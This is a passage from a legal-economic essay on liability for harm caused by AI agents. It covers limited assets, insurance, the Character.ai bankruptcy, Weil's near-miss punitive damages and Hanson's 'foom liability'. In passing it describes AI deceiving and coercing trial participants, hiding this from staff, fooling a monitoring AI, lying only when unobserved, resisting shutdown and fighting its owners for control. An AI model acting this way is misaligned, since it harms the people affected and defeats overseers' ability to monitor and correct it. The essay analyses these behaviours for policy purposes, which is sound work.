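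Research on other industries suggests that liability's effect on innovation depends on how large the liability is and who bears it. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found in 1993 that higher liability costs were associated with more spending on product research when those costs were low or moderate, because companies designed safer products, but with less spending when they were very high. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found in 2017 that medical device patents fell in American states that limited doctors' liability, probably because doctors had less reason to buy safer equipment. But in a later study, they found that after failed jaw implants led to lawsuits against a company that had supplied the raw material, suppliers of such materials withdrew from the market and innovation in implants fell sharply.

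Those suppliers earned very little from implants and faced enormous claims over products they had not designed. A developer that runs its own agents, by contrast, earns the revenue and controls the training and safeguards. The suppliers more closely resemble a small company that releases a model for free, or a developer that is liable for everything its customers do with a general-purpose system. Strict liability for a developer's own tests and agents is therefore much less likely to drive out useful work than strict liability for everything anyone does with its models.

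If full liability would still drive a useful product off the market, a government can subsidise the research openly. Excusing developers from damages is also a subsidy, but the victims pay for it, and the developers that do the most harm gain the most from it.

Relaxing the rules for developers may not help innovation among their customers either. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest AI providers now tells business customers in its commercial terms that they are "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A clinic cannot inspect an AI agent's training or fix its weaknesses, so it may decide not to buy one if it has to bear the whole risk. Holding the developer liable could make such customers more willing to use AI.

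Competition with China is a harder problem, because an American court can apply the same rule to a Chinese developer whose agent harms an American hospital but may be unable to collect the money. Strict liability would then add to the costs of American developers and hardly affect a rival with no assets in the country. The effect on competition depends on the size of the damages. Paying for an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would not change a large developer's competitive position, but paying for a much larger accident could.

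## When the damage exceeds what the defendant can pay

Damages deter a company only up to the amount it has to lose. John Summers worked out the consequences in a 1983 article, *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant*, and Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* gave the subject its usual name in 1986. The problem arises with older technology too. If a haulage firm worth $200,000 carries chlorine through a town, an accident could do $50 million of harm but cost the firm no more than $200,000.

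### How limited assets reduce care

In Shavell's basic model, society wants the lowest total of x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. More care is worthwhile until the last dollar spent on it reduces the expected harm by exactly one dollar:

−p′(x)h = 1

Here p′(x) is the change in the probability of an accident from one more dollar of care. It is negative because care lowers the risk. A company with assets y, where y is less than h, can never pay more than y. Under strict liability it therefore minimises x + p(x)y, and stops when

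−p′(x)y = 1

Each further dollar of care lowers the risk by less than the one before, so a company that counts only y stops too early.

Suppose a frontier developer's agents could cause a $1 trillion accident, perhaps by disabling payment systems in several countries. Let x be the developer's spending on care and h the harm, both in millions of dollars, so h = 1,000,000. Let the probability of the accident be p(x) = 1/(100 + x), which is 1% if the developer takes no care. Since −p′(x) = 1/(100 + x)², the right level of care satisfies (100 + x)² = 1,000,000. The developer should spend $900 million, which cuts the risk to 0.1%. If it has only $40 billion, it will instead choose x so that (100 + x)² = 40,000, spending $100 million and leaving the risk at 0.5%. It saves $800 million on care but adds $4 billion to the expected harm, nearly all of which falls on other people.

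This calculation ignores that money spent on care is no longer available to pay victims. Including this effect here raises the developer's spending only from $100 million to $100.25 million. But Randolph Beard showed in 1990 that the effect can be large enough to make a company near insolvency take more care than a rich one, because part of what it spends would otherwise have gone to its victims.

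Negligence sometimes works better here than strict liability. If the court requires $900 million of care, a developer that spends it owes nothing after an accident. A developer with $360 billion would expect to pay at least $1.1 billion in care and damages if it fell short of that standard, so it complies. A developer with $160 billion doesn't comply, because it can keep its expected total to $700 million by being careless, which is less than the $900 million it would spend on the required care.

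| Developer's assets | Care under strict liability | Risk | Care under negligence | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | None | 1% | None | 1% |
| $40 billion | $100 million | 0.5% | $100 million | 0.5% |
| $160 billion | $300 million | 0.25% | $300 million | 0.25% |
| $360 billion | $500 million | 0.17% | $900 million | 0.1% |
| $1 trillion | $900 million | 0.1% | $900 million | 0.1% |

The advantage begins at $250 billion, a quarter of the possible harm. It depends on the court knowing that $900 million is the right amount, which it could not know for a harm nobody had imagined.

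A developer's stock market value is a poor guide to y, the amount it could pay after the accident. If its agents had just shut down several countries' payment systems, its shares would be worth much less than the day before.

### Companies that expect to escape

Kovač uses "judgment-proof" more broadly, to include even a very rich developer that is indifferent to damages because it expects never to be held liable. The model can include this developer if q is the probability that it has to pay when an accident happens. The developer then minimises x + q × p(x)h. If q is 4%, q × h is $40 billion, so it spends $100 million on care, the same as the developer with $40 billion. Kovač is right that both kinds of developer take too little care, because each expects to pay less than the full harm if an accident happens.

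But the remedies differ. Requiring a rich company to hold more assets does not raise q, but a court could multiply the damages. If injurers pay for only one in every 25 accidents of a certain kind, charging 25 times the harm makes the expected payment equal the harm. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell defended punitive damages on this ground in 1998. A multiplier does not help when a company cannot pay even the original sum.

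The right remedy also depends on why q is low. The victim may never find out who caused the harm. Australia's government went almost three months without knowing that an OpenAI agent had been in its Medicare files, and a duty to report such incidents would help. The defendant may be in a country whose courts will not enforce the judgment. Or the court may decide that the harm was unforeseeable, the reason that matters most to Kovač's argument about autonomous AI. The judgment-proof problem is then really a foreseeability problem, and the remedy is to change the liability rule, for example by asking only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable.

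Kovač's wider sense does not fit a developer that has never thought of the harm, because such a developer has no expectation of escaping liability for it. The developer acts as if p were zero, and neither y nor q affects its choice.

Limited assets still weaken a company's incentive to prevent harms it hasn't imagined when it knows that surprises happen. A company that could prevent $20 million of surprise damage a year by spending $10 million on monitoring won't do so if it expects to pay for less than half of the damage.

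### The bankruptcy of Character

Character Technologies, the maker of the chatbot app Character.ai, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It estimated its assets and its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million each, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*, and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. At that rate, $100 million would last about a year, and lawsuits over serious injuries often take longer.

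Families had sued Character.ai, alleging that its chatbots encouraged children to harm or kill themselves. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that Kentucky and Pennsylvania also sued the company, with Pennsylvania alleging that a chatbot had posed as a licensed psychiatrist.

These claims were only part of the company's trouble. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that attributes the bankruptcy to high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". But Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that the business was unsustainable even without the legal problems. From January to August, the company spent about $7 million a month on computing power, while its total monthly revenue had never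 exceeded $5.3 million.

When a company files for bankruptcy in the United States, most private lawsuits against it automatically halt. People with injury claims usually rank as unsecured creditors, who share whatever remains after secured lenders and the costs of the case are paid. In its blog notice *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character says it wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, so the buyers would get the technology without the old lawsuits.

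At an auction in December, a new company called Smirks and Pangs won the app and the business for $24.7 million in cash, and Disney won a licence to some of the technology for $20 million in cash (Channel NewsAsia, *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*). Character.ai's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), values the Smirks and Pangs bid at over $32 million because it includes more than cash. If the $44.7 million in cash were all the creditors had to share, it would cover between 45% and 89% of the estimated liabilities, before bankruptcy costs. The shortfall could be larger, since nobody knows what the undecided claims are worth.

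The sales were not yet final. *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (Geoghegan, 2026) reports that attorneys general who opposed the sales asked the judge on 3 December to postpone the hearing by a week.

The case illustrates only half of Kovač's argument. Character may be unable to pay in full, but a company that offers companionship to teenagers can hardly claim that it couldn't have imagined harm to a distressed teenager. The bankruptcy also doesn't show that a lack of money made the company careless. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023, and when it designed the product it may well have expected to be able to pay for any harm.

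Google's 2024 deal with Character shows how quickly the money available to victims can shrink. Google licensed Character's technology and rehired its founders. The Wall Street Journal put the price at about $2.7 billion, part of which bought out Character's shareholders. Nothing suggests that anyone arranged the deal to avoid claims, but later claimants generally can't recover money already paid to shareholders.

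The families also sued Google in several of their cases, and early in 2026 Google and Character agreed to settle those cases. Suing a richer party connected with the harm is an old answer to the judgment-proof problem, and it also applies when people misuse AI. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* that terrorists who used AI to build a weapon could pay hardly any of the damages, which raises the question of whether the developer should be liable too.

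The law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman went further in 1991 and proposed that shareholders pay any damages their company could not, in proportion to their holdings. An investor with 1% of a developer would owe 1% of the unpaid damages. Investors would have a reason to ask about safety before they bought shares. But collecting from thousands of them in many countries would be slow and expensive.

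### Minimum assets

A legislature could bar companies from a dangerous activity unless they own enough to pay for the harm it could cause. In the example, a minimum of $160 billion in assets would make every developer that stayed in business spend at least $300 million on care.

Shavell examined this remedy in a 2005 article and found that it also keeps out companies whose activity would be worthwhile. In the example, a developer that takes proper care spends $900 million on care and causes $1 billion of expected harm, for a total cost of $1.9 billion. If its work is worth $3 billion to society, it should go ahead. But a law that required it to be able to pay $1 trillion, the cost of the worst accident, would shut out nearly every company. A lower minimum would exclude fewer developers but leave more of the problem unsolved.

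Regulators would also have to decide what counts as an asset. Much of an AI company's value is in its models and prospects, which creditors may not be able to sell for much. Three years after investors valued Character at $1 billion, its assets sold for $44.7 million in cash, even though no court had ordered it to pay a large judgment in that time.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil and colleagues recommend compulsory insurance for some uses of AI. A company that cannot pay $1 trillion may be able to afford insurance against a 0.1% chance of owing that much, which would cost $1 billion if the insurer charged only the expected loss. Whether the company then takes enough care depends on what the insurer can observe.

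If the insurer can observe care and prices it accurately, the premium is p(x)h. The developer then minimises x + p(x)h, the same total society wants to minimise, and chooses $900 million of care. If the insurer can't observe care, it has to charge the same premium whatever the developer does. The developer then gains nothing from care and spends nothing on it, whereas without insurance it would have spent $100 million to protect its own $40 billion.

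| Arrangement for a developer with $40 billion | Care | Risk | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $100 million | 0.5% | None |
| Full cover, and the insurer observes care | $900 million | 0.1% | $1 billion |
| Full cover, and the insurer cannot observe care | None | 1% | $10 billion |
| Developer pays the first $40 billion, and the insurer cannot observe care | $100 million | 0.5% | $4.8 billion |

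When an insurer can't observe how much care the developer takes, full insurance therefore doubles the risk compared with no insurance. With a deductible equal to its own assets, the developer takes as much care as it would without insurance, but the victims get paid.

AI insurers can observe some things about the systems they cover. Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026), an interview with the insurance lawyer David Halbreich, notes that underwriters now ask for evaluation results, records of bias tests and descriptions of how people supervise the system. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* adds that insurers often in effect audit the AI by testing it in simulations before they sell a policy.

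These methods suit finished products better than frontier research. An insurer that had tested only OpenAI's public products would have learned little about the risk of the Hugging Face attack, which came mainly from an unreleased model in an internal test. The insurer would have needed to know that OpenAI was not running its monitoring software on that test.

An insurer can also check after an accident how careful the company was, and refuse to pay if the company misdescribed its precautions. Halbreich warns that answers on an application form can become warranties that an insurer later uses to deny a claim. The risk of denial gives the company a reason to be truthful, but a denied claim leaves the victim unpaid. For compulsory motor insurance, many countries solve this by making the insurer pay the injured person first and then recover the money from the driver.

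Motor insurers also benefit from having records of millions of past accidents and customers whose accidents are mostly independent of each other. Weil and colleagues note that many businesses will build on models from a few developers, so one model's failure could affect all of them. An insurer covering a thousand clinics that use the same agent might have to pay for all of them on the same day, which would almost never happen with a thousand drivers.

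Legislatures also tend not to update compulsory insurance minimums. American truckers who carry ordinary freight between states must have $750,000 of coverage, the same amount as in 1985, although prices have roughly tripled since then.

### What insurers cover in 2026

Businesses usually buy a commercial general liability policy, which pays when they injure somebody or damage somebody's property. Insurers are now excluding AI-related claims from these policies. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed with regulators in 49 states by mid-2026. The count doesn't show how many policies contain an exclusion.

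National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes three standard clauses that insurers can add to policies to exclude harm arising from generative AI. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and injuries such as defamation. A second excludes only injuries such as defamation, and a third excludes only bodily injury and property damage from a business's products or completed work. A company that sells an AI agent and has the third clause in its policy would have to pay for such harm itself.

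The hospital whose records were lost would gain little from the seller's general liability policy even without these clauses, because the standard form does not treat electronic data as tangible property. The seller would need cyber insurance or a policy that covers professional errors.

Many other policies don't mention AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that claims under them may end in disputes. Silence can still help the policyholder, because older policies often promise broad cover, while some of the new policies written for AI have surprising gaps, as Bloomberg Law points out. Some of these new policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which on a strict reading would exclude every large neural network. Both kinds could fail to cover an agent that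 does something nobody planned, so they may be weakest for uncontemplated harm.

Timing can also leave a gap in coverage. Policies for professional errors usually cover claims made during the policy period, whenever the mistake happened. If an AI system does harm that nobody notices for five years, the claim falls under the policy in force in the fifth year, and the insurer may have added an exclusion by then.

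The largest developers can't buy enough cover. Insurers who specialise in AI told the Hindustan Times' source that the biggest companies' potential liabilities run to tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. The reinsurer Munich Re offers a policy for errors by AI models with a limit of $50 million, half of what Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for after the July attack. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the big developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He has an interest in describing a large unmet demand, but Anthropic gives a similar warning in its prospectus. In a passage quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, the company warns that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

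A law that required frontier developers to insure against a $1 trillion accident would therefore amount to a ban, and some people in the industry want the government to cover the largest losses instead. Requiring $50 million of cover is feasible, but it would hardly affect how a large developer prepares for a disaster. Compulsory insurance works much better for a small company. Suppose a start-up with $2 million sells clinics an agent that might do $30 million of harm. Insurers can provide that much cover and can test the one product the start-up sells.

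*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) treats the shortage of cover mainly as an obstacle to using AI. It may be one, but slower adoption is the right result if insurers decline a risk because they think the expected harm exceeds any premium the customer would pay. It may not be the right result if they decline because they have no data, and an outsider can't easily tell which reason applies.

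### A tax equal to the expected harm

The government could also charge for the risk before any accident. Shavell's example is a firm with $100,000 that has a 1% chance of causing a $1 million loss. The expected harm is $10,000, but under strict liability the firm expects to pay only 1% of its $100,000, or $1,000. It can afford a $10,000 tax, which would make it pay for the full expected harm.

The tax improves care only if it falls when the firm becomes more careful. If OpenAI runs tens of thousands of AI agents, a fixed charge for each one would give it a reason to run fewer, but no reason to turn on its monitoring software. The government therefore needs to observe how careful the firm is, as an insurer does, and also estimate the probability and size of the harm.

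Even a tax based on a poor estimate of the harm can work better than liability when a company's assets are small compared with the harm. Suppose the government taxes a developer that has $40 billion in assets, but estimates the possible harm at only $100 billion, a tenth of the true figure. The developer then solves (100 + x)² = 100,000, where x is its spending on care in millions of dollars, and spends about $216 million, more than twice what it would spend under strict liability. An overestimate would also do damage, by making the developer spend too much on care or give up useful work.

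If nobody has thought of a harm, the government will estimate it at zero and won't tax it. Officials could add a general charge for unforeseen harms, based for example on how many AI agents have open access to the internet, but they would have little evidence for the amount. Strict liability needs no such estimate, because courts set damages after the harm has happened. So a tax works best for known dangers that could cause more damage than a company's assets can cover, while liability works better for unforeseen harms if the company can pay for them.

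### Electronic persons

In a 2017 resolution on robots, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider, among other options, giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots legal status as "electronic persons", which would themselves be responsible for making good the damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018. The Commission never proposed it, and in 2020 the Parliament called for rules making clear that AI systems have no legal personality.

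Legal personality doesn't require a mind. A limited company is a legal person because the law lets it own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Making an AI system a legal person appeals to victims because they would have one obvious defendant and wouldn't have to work out whether the developer, the business that deployed the system or the user was at fault.

Kovač objects that a robot defendant would have nothing to lose. It would own only what somebody gave it, and if its liability replaced the company's, the company would give it very little. In the $1 trillion example, any defendant with less than $10 billion spends nothing on care. A developer with far more than that could also avoid any reason to spend on care by turning each of its agents into a separate legal person.

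Companies have done this without robots. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi had run over a pedestrian. Its owner had divided his business into ten corporations with two cabs each, and each cab carried only the $10,000 of insurance that the law then required. The state's highest court held that the corporations' lack of money was not enough reason to make the owner pay personally. With electronic persons, a developer could divide its business the same way thousands of times at almost no cost.

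This objection applies less to the proposals of the two scholars best known for taking AI personality seriously than to the Parliament's suggestion. In 1992 Lawrence Solum imagined an AI that managed a trust, and argued that it could carry insurance to pay for its mistakes. The insurer would have to be able to observe how careful the AI was, as with any other defendant. In 2018 Gunther Teubner proposed that software agents have only partial legal capacity. An agent could commit a legal wrong, but the company using it would have to pay, much as an employer pays for an employee's wrongs. This keeps the company's money at stake and, like proposals to give AI agents legal duties, does not require the agents to own anything.

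In 2024, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein turned Kovač's objection around by arguing that a very capable AI that could own property and make contracts would stand to lose by attacking people and gain by trading with them. The threat of damages would then deter the AI itself, as it deters a person. This deterrence works only if the AI has lasting goals that money helps it achieve. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face reached the end of their runs before the attack was over, and it is hard to see what a court could have taken from them years later.

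## Charging for catastrophes no court could compensate

Compulsory insurance can pay for damages beyond a developer's own assets, but only up to the amount of coverage insurers will sell. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 podcast interview, Weil says that policies usually cover at most about $10 billion. American regulators value a life saved at roughly $10 million, so a $10 billion policy would cover about a thousand deaths.

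A risk is uninsurable if the harm could exceed what the developer and its insurers can pay. An AI accident that killed a million people would bankrupt the companies liable and leave most of the victims' families uncompensated. A worse one might leave no working courts, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue. Once the harm exceeds everything the company can lose, the company loses no more if the harm is larger still.

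Weil imagines a company that has a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The company's expected gain is $50 billion. At $10 million a life, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80,000 trillion, so a one-in-a-million chance of them is an expected loss of $80 billion. The gamble is bad for the world, but a selfish company would take it. Its executives would die too, but Weil points out that their own loss would be far smaller than everyone else's.

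### Damages for a near miss

Nobody could collect damages after the catastrophe, so Weil wants courts to charge for the risk beforehand. They would do this in near misses, where the actual harm is small enough to compensate but shows that a much larger one was possible. The court would then add punitive damages equal to the expected harm from the catastrophe that could have happened.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) describes an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining. It hides this from the staff and fools a simpler AI meant to monitor it. The drug injures 100 participants, who each recover $100,000 in compensatory damages, for a total of $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1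 trillion on average. That is an expected harm of $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million.

Weil calls this a near miss because a system with larger ambitions might have behaved well until it could do more damage, and its deployers could not have been confident that its failure would be small. A 0.2% risk means one catastrophe in every 500 such deployments. If each deployment leads to a $2 billion award, developers pay $1 trillion in total, the cost of the catastrophe.

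The full formula, which Weil gives in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, divides the money among plaintiffs:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

S is one plaintiff's punitive damages, and N is the expected uninsurable harm, $2 billion here. C_P is that plaintiff's loss, and C_T is the total compensable loss expected from the defendant's conduct. E_P is an elasticity that measures how much the risk of catastrophe falls when the developer takes precautions against this plaintiff's kind of injury. E_A is the average of that elasticity over all the compensable injuries.

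Suppose half of the $10 million loss came from deception and half from misread dosage labels. If precautions that halve the deception also halve the risk of catastrophe, the elasticity is 1. If precautions that halve the misreadings cut that risk by only 10%, the elasticity is 0.2. The deceived participants then share about $1.67 billion and the others about $330 million. The developer therefore gains most from preventing the kind of accident most closely connected to the catastrophe.

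### When the estimate is wrong

The award depends directly on the jury's estimate of the risk. If many dangerous deployments never lead to a lawsuit, the award also needs a multiplier, as other damages do when injurers often escape them.

| Chance of catastrophe found by the jury | Award if every such deployment leads to a lawsuit | Award if one in ten does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (ten times too low) | $200 million | $2 billion |
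| 0.2% (correct) | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| 2% (ten times too high) | $20 billion | $200 billion |

With a correct estimate and one lawsuit in ten, each participant would receive $200 million for a $100,000 injury. The largest award in the table would bankrupt most developers, which brings back the problem the scheme was meant to solve.

Weil's formula corrects for missing lawsuits if courts apply it as he defines it. If only one deployment in ten injures anybody, and the plaintiffs in that case lose $10 million, then C_T, the compensable loss expected at the outset, is $1 million, and the plaintiffs receive ten times N. But Weil also says courts could estimate C_T from the harm the system has actually done. C_T would then be $10 million, the award would stay at $2 billion, and the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk.

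How much an error in a jury's estimate of the risk matters depends on how developers respond to it. In the earlier example of a possible $1 trillion accident, a developer should spend $900 million on care. If it expects juries to find a tenth of the true risk, it spends about $216 million, and if it expects them to find ten times the true risk, it spends about $3.1 billion. The cost of care plus the expected harm is about $3.4 billion in both cases, compared with $1.9 billion at the right level of care. Under ordinary strict liability, a developer with assets of $40 billion takes so little care that the total is $5.1 billion. In this example, damages based on a very poor estimate are still better than no such damages, provided that the developer can pay them and that juries find a lower risk when it has been more careful.

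Weil argues that juries can be inaccurate as long as they are not biased in one direction. This is true if the awards that are too high and too low average out to the correct amount. But if the correct award is $2 billion, and half of juries find ten times the true risk while half find a tenth of it, the awards are $20 billion and $200 million, and the average is about five times too high.

He also argues that every policy on catastrophic risk relies on an estimate of that risk, and that a jury has an advantage over a regulator because it makes its estimate after a system has failed. However, N is the risk a reasonable person would have estimated when the company trained or deployed the system. The accident may help show what the company should have known, but jurors are not supposed to raise their estimate merely because it happened, and they may find that hard when they have just heard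 how an AI deceived a hundred people.

### Malice and the limit on ratios

Under existing American law, the trial participants might get no punitive damages, because they would have to show malice or recklessness and most companies that deploy a misaligned system believe it is safe. But Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks a developer would invite punitive damages if it defended releasing a dangerous model by saying it could not reduce the danger. A company's published warnings, like those in Anthropic's prospectus, could also help prove recklessness if it did little about the danger.

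The Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected punitive damages of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid. The ratio in Weil's example is 200 to 1, and it would be 2,000 to 1 if only one deployment in ten led to a lawsuit.

Weil notes that some precedents support high ratios. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), TXO had used a bogus claim to try to cheat Alliance out of oil and gas royalties. The Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages although Alliance had lost only $19,000, and the main opinion considered what Alliance would have lost if the scheme had worked. But TXO had acted in bad faith, and the Court explained in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that the potential harm in such cases was harm to the plaintiff. Nearly all of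 Weil's $1 trillion would fall on people who are not plaintiffs.

He doesn't expect judges to make these changes. Judges have not followed Polinsky and Shavell's 1998 proposal on punitive damages, and he points out that both are much more prestigious than he is. He therefore prefers legislation. A statute could remove the malice requirement. It would also give developers advance notice of what they might owe, which would answer the objection that they had no fair warning.

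A statute could not overrule *Philip Morris*, though. A legislature might get around the decision by having the developer pay most of the money to the state, which would also avoid giving $20 million to somebody with a $100,000 injury. But such a payment would look like a fine, and the Constitution forbids excessive fines too.

### Near misses that never reach a court

These damages can cover larger catastrophes when near misses are more common. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If that loss is $10 billion, they can cover harms up to $10 trillion. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the limit falls to $100 billion.

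Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil for AXRP, worried that a very capable AI would either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil replied that some systems will try to take control and fail, and that others will have goals too narrow to make them hide what they do. Even if one system would give no warning, a slightly different version might, and the developer can't be sure which version it has trained. He adds that his proposal can work without a near miss, because developers who expect one will take precautions to avoid paying damages. But he accepts that it fails for dangers that seem unlikely to give any warning, and that a government might have to approve AI systems before release to address those, as it does with new drugs.

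Developers may also try to prevent the small accidents instead of the large one. The company running the drug trial could penalise every lie it catches during training and end up with a system that lies only when it won't be caught. Weil replies that this would reduce C_T but not N. If the company halves the number of injured participants and leaves the risk of catastrophe unchanged, the remaining 50 share the same $2 billion.

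That works only while some accidents still happen. As Weil acknowledges, a company that eliminates the small accidents pays nothing. A company that makes them very rare may also pay too little. If only one deployment in a hundred led to a lawsuit, the award would have to be $200 billion, which the company could not pay.

A company can also hide an accident. Liability already discourages developers from investigating and disclosing harm, and Weil's proposal would strengthen this effect. If the injuries in the drug trial came to light, it would raise what the company owed from $10 million to $2.01 billion. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for developers that fail to discover and disclose harm they cause, but this would help only if somebody else found out about the harm. Even a public near miss may lead to no claim for damages, as happened after the attack on Hugging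 Face.

A very large award could itself be dangerous. A company that expects to lose a lawsuit it can't afford may "gamble for resurrection", as Ramakrishnan puts it, by taking risks that might earn enough to save it, because it would probably go bankrupt otherwise. He fears that a frontier developer in this position would race even faster to build AI with vastly superhuman general abilities.

### What a near miss can reveal about unimagined harms

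To estimate N, evaluators would first list the ways a system could cause an uninsurable catastrophe. For each one, they would estimate the probability that the system is capable of it and the probability that it would do it if it could. They would multiply these by the harm and add up the results. Weil calls the total a lower bound because it leaves out anything the evaluators did not consider, including harms that nobody has conceived of.

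The legal definition of N largely excludes such harms too, because a reasonable person with the information available at the time could have made at most a general allowance for surprises.

Some evidence bears on that allowance. Weil lists warning signs such as seeking power, deceiving people, resisting shutdown and colluding with other AI systems. A system that deceives its supervisors can hide many kinds of harm, including kinds they have never thought of, so the drug trial is also some evidence about those unforeseen harms. Precautions against deception would reduce the risk of all these harms.

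Records of past incidents could even be used to estimate the probability that the next incident will be of a new kind. Suppose investigators sort 200 AI incidents by kind and find that 10 kinds have occurred exactly once. A formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, developing an idea of Alan Turing's, puts the probability at about 10/200, or 5%. But the formula assumes that the next incident comes from the same source as the earlier ones, which is doubtful when each new model has new abilities. It also doesn't estimate how much damage the new kind of incident would do, and a jury would need that estimate to calculate N.

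People would learn much more from a small accident of an entirely new kind, because they could describe the harm and look for larger versions of it. Later developers would then have contemplated that kind of harm, but the developer that caused the first accident would not have. It would therefore be hard to justify charging that first developer based on what it should have known.

### Foom liability

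The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a rule that doesn't require anyone to estimate the risk of catastrophe. "Foom" is slang for an AI that improves itself so fast that its owners lose control of it. Hanson argues in *Foom Liability* that such a specific disaster should have many near misses, in which an AI tries to hide its plans or resist its owners and fails. He would hold owners strictly liable for certain harms done through AI, require them to insure, and set damages at

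D = (M + H) × F^N

H is the victims' loss. The legislature chooses M, an amount above zero, and F, a multiplier above one. N, which Weil defines differently, is the number of the following conditions that contributed to the harm.

- The AI was improving itself.
- It acted as an agent.
- It had a wide scope of tasks.
- It deceived people intentionally.
- Its owner monitored it negligently.
- Its values changed greatly.
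- It fought its owners for control of itself.
- It stole property from people other than its owners.

Suppose M is $1 million and F is 3. In Weil's drug trial, a jury might find agency, deception and negligent monitoring. The total would be $11 million × 27, or $297 million. If the jury also found that the system had a wide scope of tasks, the total would rise to $891 million.

Hanson is less worried about AI catastrophe than many people who write about it, and wants a policy that does a lot of good if the risk is high but little harm if it is low. People who accepted the formula would have only M and F left to argue about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, said he could see the rule helping if it were enforced worldwide. The blog post *foom liability* recounts a first impression that the rule amounted to a near-total ban, then revises it and ends up favouring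 compulsory insurance of $10 billion to $100 billion for the most ambitious developers.

Weil finds the formula arbitrary. It gives every condition the same weight, and many of the conditions are matters of degree, so juries would keep much of the discretion that Hanson wants to take away. This is a serious weakness because one doubtful answer triples the damages. Weil would still welcome a statutory formula that was easier to apply than his own, if somebody could devise a good enough one.

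Hanson's rule has an advantage for uncontemplated harm. Its conditions describe the AI and its owner, so a jury can check them without imagining what the catastrophe would have been. But because the rule is so simple, the damages may be much higher or lower than the actual risk would justify.

### The nuclear bargain

Governments faced a similar problem when private companies first considered building nuclear power plants. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) explains that the available insurance was not enough to reassure investors, who feared claims larger than their companies could pay.

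The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a nuclear accident at the most insurance the industry can obtain, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025). The money now comes in two layers. The operator of a large plant buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Above that, the operators owe nothing, and Congress has promised only to consider what else to do for the victims. The worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million, so the operators have never paid into the second layer.

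Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a similar scheme for AI catastrophes that are large but still insurable. It would cover events that cause catastrophic losses or "easily could have caused" them. Developers of frontier models would have to carry insurance and would be strictly liable for the harm from such an event, up to a cap. Nobody else in the supply chain would be liable.

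One reason for the insurance is a form of the winner's curse. In an auction, the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. Trout expects the most successful AI developers to be the ones that most underestimate the risks. A premium makes them pay according to someone else's estimate of those risks.

Trout also expects insurers to make developers safer, as nuclear insurers have done for power plants. Those insurers pool their money and send engineers to inspect the plants. The operators also run their own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which once got a utility's senior executives dismissed by taking warnings the utility had ignored to its board and the regulator. Each operator has a reason to support this oversight, because it may have to help pay for another's accident.

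AI developers could agree to a similar pool. If five of them each promised $40 billion, the pool would total $200 billion, far more than insurers offer today. But there are only a few frontier developers, compared with more than 90 American reactors, and a disaster caused by one developer might destroy much of the others' value just when they had to pay.

Weil rejects the Price-Anderson model for AI because it caps liability. The public bears any losses above the cap, so developers have no financial reason to prevent them. He thinks this may be tolerable for nuclear power because regulators know how to make plants safe, although he also thinks their rules have almost entirely stifled the industry. Nobody knows which rules would make very capable AI safe, so he wants developers to bear the risk of the worst accidents themselves or through private insurance. He says a cap makes sense only if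 the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims.

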